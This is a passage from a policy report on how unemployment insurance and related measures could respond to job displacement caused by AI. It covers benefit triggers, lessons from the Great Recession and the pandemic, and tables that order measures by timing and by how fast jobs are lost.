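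Other labour-side proposals would add benefits specifically for workers displaced by AI. In *Solidarity Insurance*, PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes taxing AI platforms to pay for these benefits and letting worker organisations run unemployment insurance, as unions do in parts of northern Europe. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* argues that these workers should get at least what workers displaced by trade got. A House bill reported by Allwork.Space (2026) would link AI companies' taxes to unemployment and spend the money on creating jobs.

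If a benefit covers only workers who lost their jobs because of AI, someone has to decide whether AI caused each job loss. TAA investigators had the easier task of deciding whether imports were the cause, and their investigations still delayed help. Some state bills have the same weakness. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a New Jersey proposal to require 90 days' notice when AI leads a firm to lay off more than 25 people. A firm could avoid the longer notice by giving another reason for the layoffs. In the first few months after New York added an automation box to its layoff notices, no employer ticked it. Requiring 90 days' notice for all large layoffs would be simpler and harder to evade.

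Federal lawmakers have mostly dealt with AI separately from general insurance. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills in the year to March 2026 explicitly aimed at measuring or addressing AI's effects on jobs.

### How late would a trigger be?

The United States has had a trigger since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks of payments for people who have used up their regular unemployment benefits, which last up to 26 weeks in most states. A state must switch the programme on when both of these are true:

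*insured unemployment rate, averaged over 13 weeks ≥ 5%*

*that rate ≥ 1.2 × its average in the same weeks of the previous two years*

The insured rate counts only people claiming regular benefits, as a share of the jobs the insurance covers. States can also choose a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, which must average at least 6.5% over three months and be at least 1.1 times its level a year or two earlier. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis* (2025) attributes part of the delay to the averaging, because several bad weeks have to accumulate before the average rises enough.

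The Great Recession shows how much the rule matters. Suppose a worker lost a job on 3 December 2007, in the month the recession began, and claimed 26 weeks of regular benefits. Those benefits would have run out at the start of June 2008. Congress passed emergency benefits on 30 June, according to Equitable Growth's *New research on the Great Recession*, and they began in July. The table compares Congress's response with what three triggers would have done, using today's figures for national unemployment and treating the country as one state.

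| Rule | Unemployment meets the condition | Extra benefits begin | Time without benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month average up 0.5 points from its low of the past year | February 2008 | Could begin in late March 2008 | None |
| No trigger (what Congress did) | – | July 2008 | About 5 weeks |
| Three-month average of 5.5% | July 2008 | About early September 2008 | About 14 weeks |
| Three-month average of 6.5% | December 2008 | About mid-February 2009 | About 37 weeks |

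The trigger dates include the wait for official figures and about two weeks for the change to take effect. Some states would have qualified earlier than the national average and others later.

In this case both triggers that wait for a set level of unemployment would have been slower than Congress. But Congress was unusually quick in 2008, and even a late trigger gives some protection when Congress can't agree. The emergency programmes of 1991 and 2002 began after those recessions had ended (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*). Congress can also let help lapse. Emergency benefits stopped three times in 2010 alone, the longest time for seven weeks (Congdon and Vroman, *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*, 2021).

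The trigger in the first row comes from the economist Claudia Sahm, who designed it for cash payments to the public. Brookings Institution's *Direct stimulus payments to individuals* puts the cost of those payments at about 0.7% of GDP. The trigger responds faster than one that requires high unemployment, because it only requires a rise. It also gives false alarms. On the figures published at the time, unemployment met the condition in July 2024, and no recession followed. Payments of 0.7% of GDP would have cost around $200 billion.

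Extending unemployment benefits on a false alarm would cost much less, because few people are out of work for more than 26 weeks when jobs are plentiful. But an early trigger could raise unemployment, because it would usually extend benefits that are still short. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) compared states with different trigger rules over five decades and found that extensions raised unemployment substantially when benefits were short but had little effect when they already lasted a long time.

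### People and periods that the trigger misses

Unemployment may be the wrong signal of AI-driven job loss, because it can miss people firms never hired. Starting from 4.5% unemployment, about 1.7 million more people would have to be looking for work at once before the rate reached 5.5%. Anthropic therefore wants governments to also watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the labour force, but its policy tiers still depend mainly on unemployment.

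The insured rate is even harder to push up. In 2018, only 28% of unemployed Americans received regular benefits. If that share stayed the same, overall unemployment would have to reach roughly 18% before the insured rate reached 5%. The real threshold is lower because the share usually rises in a recession, when more of the unemployed have been laid off. The high threshold still helps explain why Extended Benefits gave almost no timely help in past recessions, as Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese found.

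Comparing unemployment with earlier years also ends benefits too soon. If unemployment has been 9% for two years, it has to reach 9.9% in the third year for the optional trigger to stay on. Congress had to relax this rule in 2010. According to *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States*, the rule again ended benefits too early in the pandemic, while many people were still long-term unemployed. When the trigger turns off in a state, payments stop at once, even for people partway through their extra weeks.

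Sahm's trigger has a related limit, because unemployment can stay high after it stops rising. A law could start help when unemployment rises quickly and end it only when the rate has fallen. That would have covered the worker in the example without cutting off people in a long slump.

### A trigger can't pay anyone by itself

Congress passed tax rebates in mid-February 2008, and the government began paying them about ten weeks later, by the end of April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and Direct Payments to Individuals*. Sahm's trigger would have fired in early March, so with the same preparation time the money would have arrived in mid-May, later than it did. The trigger would have saved time only if the payment system had already been in place.

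The same problem occurred on a larger scale during the pandemic. New claims for unemployment benefits jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. Congress created new benefits on 27 March 2020, more than a month before Minnesota's trigger for Extended Benefits fired on 3 May. But by April nearly every state's computer system had crashed, Evermore reports, and in May criminal gangs began flooding the new programmes with false claims. Some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud.

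Improvised rules made things worse. On 8 August President Trump announced an extra payment to replace a weekly supplement that had expired. By 5 September, when the money ran out, fewer than half the states had set it up. States also had to ask people who had claimed all year to go back and give a reason for being out of work each week. Those who didn't reply could receive a demand for repayment, even if they had never heard of the new requirement.

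The emergency programmes still paid about $850 billion to 53 million people, and Evermore considers them a success overall. Their lesson is that states need to prepare their systems before a crisis. Congress had given states $1 billion for administration shortly beforehand, too late for them to rebuild old systems. It later provided $2 billion for improvements but halved that in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that states had already received.

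States seem little better prepared now. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* finds that over the past year many states failed to increase payments in line with the number of people out of work. Part of the problem is that many people don't apply for benefits; in a 2022 federal survey, almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified had not.

Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* lists groups who can't qualify for benefits, including graduates looking for a first job, people returning to work, and the self-employed. It suggests a jobseeker's allowance, a modest weekly payment for people without enough work history. Weaker hiring of young people is the clearest sign so far of a possible AI effect on jobs, so without such an allowance, an insurance system prepared for mass layoffs could still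 fail to cover the people affected first.

### Which measures belong where

The table sorts the main measures by when they should be available. A measure can need a law years before it pays anyone.

| Measure | When | Finding behind the placement | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment systems and trained staff | Before displacement is visible | States couldn't pay on time in 2020 | Case evidence, but from nearly every state |
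| Monthly data on hiring by age and occupation | Before displacement is visible | Young people's employment fell behind in exposed jobs without more of them leaving | Correlational as to AI's role |
| Longer notice | Law in place beforehand | Swedish workers spent 1.3 months less without work | Causal, but for white-collar workers in their fifties |
| Jobseeker's allowance | Law in place beforehand | Insurance excludes most new entrants | The gap is well documented, the remedy untested |
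| Information and registration at the workplace | Once a site is due to close or shrink | Many eligible workers knew too little about TAA to apply | Survey evidence, no test of the effect on jobs |
| Advice with obligations | Under notice, for high-risk workers | Employment was 5 points higher after four months | One randomised trial, with no clear gain by six months |
| Retraining before layoff | Only where most of the group will lose their jobs | Early courses broke even in the worked example when half the trainees were displaced | Arithmetic, plus case evidence of low take-up |
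| Job-search help | First weeks after layoff | Unemployment was shorter in several trials | Causal, with small effects |
| Wage insurance | After layoff, under rules set beforehand | It raised employment for about two years | Causal near age 50 |
| Long courses | After layoff, if skills are obsolete | TAA raised earnings for most of a decade | Causal for borderline cases |

Measures such as faster benefit payments and longer notice come first partly because little would be wasted if AI displaced hardly anyone. They would still help people who lose their jobs for other reasons, whereas much of the spending on a large retraining programme for programmers would be wasted.

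Retraining before layoff is the hardest policy to place in the order. Leibenluft's argument for acting quickly supports it, but take-up has been low, and AI exposure scores can't identify groups in which most people will lose their jobs. Requiring a written redundancy plan first, as the EU's adjustment fund now does, is a more promising way to decide whom to retrain than using a list of exposed occupations.

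Notice and wage insurance should be general rights, with the same rules whatever caused the layoff, and workers should know those rules before they start looking for work. The US wage insurance results come from workers who lost their jobs to trade, and Anthropic itself notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The effects of a wider programme for people displaced by AI should therefore be measured carefully from the start.

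### How the order changes with the speed of job loss

Suppose job losses come at a steady rate and a new programme takes a year to pass and set up after they begin. If the losses are spread over ten years, a tenth of the workers lose their jobs before the programme starts. If they are spread over two years, half do. More of the response therefore has to be in place beforehand when job losses come faster.

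| | Slow | Fast | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data on hiring, support for new entrants | Regular benefits, paid on time | Benefits that don't stop while jobs remain scarce |
| Next | Notice, job-search help, ordinary adult education | Automatic extensions, short job-search help | A common minimum income, public spending on jobs |
| Later | Retraining for people whose skills are obsolete | Longer courses, as places open up | Retraining for the work that remains |
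| Slowing the change | Little need | Most useful at the start | Buys time but doesn't replace the lost work |

If AI removed two million American jobs over ten years, or 200,000 a year, ordinary unemployment insurance could absorb the increase, because employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in a normal year. Many firms could shrink by hiring less rather than laying people off, so the people most affected would be those looking for a first job. A policy triggered by the unemployment rate would probably never take effect. Colleges would have time to change their courses, and investment accounts would have time to grow.

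If the same losses came within a year or two, income support would have to come before training. A working payment system can take on more claimants within weeks, but a college can't train new teachers that fast, and this is the bottleneck in Levy Yeyati's model. Regular unemployment benefits matter more at this stage than extended ones. In 2009, when unemployment averaged 9.3%, total benefit payments were $98 billion higher than in 2007, and almost half of the increase went to people in their first months of unemployment.

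Any attempt to slow the change would also have to start early. A government that waited for 10% unemployment would be protecting only the workers who still had jobs, and it might need another year to write the rules. The case for preparing powers to slow the change is based on models, so it is weaker than the case for repairing payment systems, which failed in practice.

Lasting displacement, which could follow either slow or fast change, would make some otherwise sensible measures poor ones. Two years of wage insurance helps a person through a temporary setback, but only if there are jobs to take. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve work that has no future. In this case, Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures and would gradually move unemployment benefits towards the same amount for everyone. It argues that paying people according to what they used to earn is hard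 to justify after several years. Nobody has tested these ideas in an economy that has permanently lost much of its demand for labour. The Swedish closures at Uddevalla and LKAB suggest that publicly funded jobs can help for years, but each involved one employer in a country where most people still had work.

Governments won't know at first whether job losses are temporary or permanent. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and took until 2016 to return to its earlier level, so even a temporary shock can look permanent for years. A government that wrongly assumes the shock is temporary will end people's benefits while jobs are still scarce, while one that wrongly assumes it is permanent will overspend, and some people may search less. Congdon and Vroman cite an estimate that longer benefits raised unemployment by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2011, mostly because fewer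 people gave up looking for work. Acosta and colleagues' results suggest that the effect could be larger at the start of a slump. Continuing support while jobs are scarce, and reviewing it as hiring and wages recover, therefore looks safer than setting an end date in advance.
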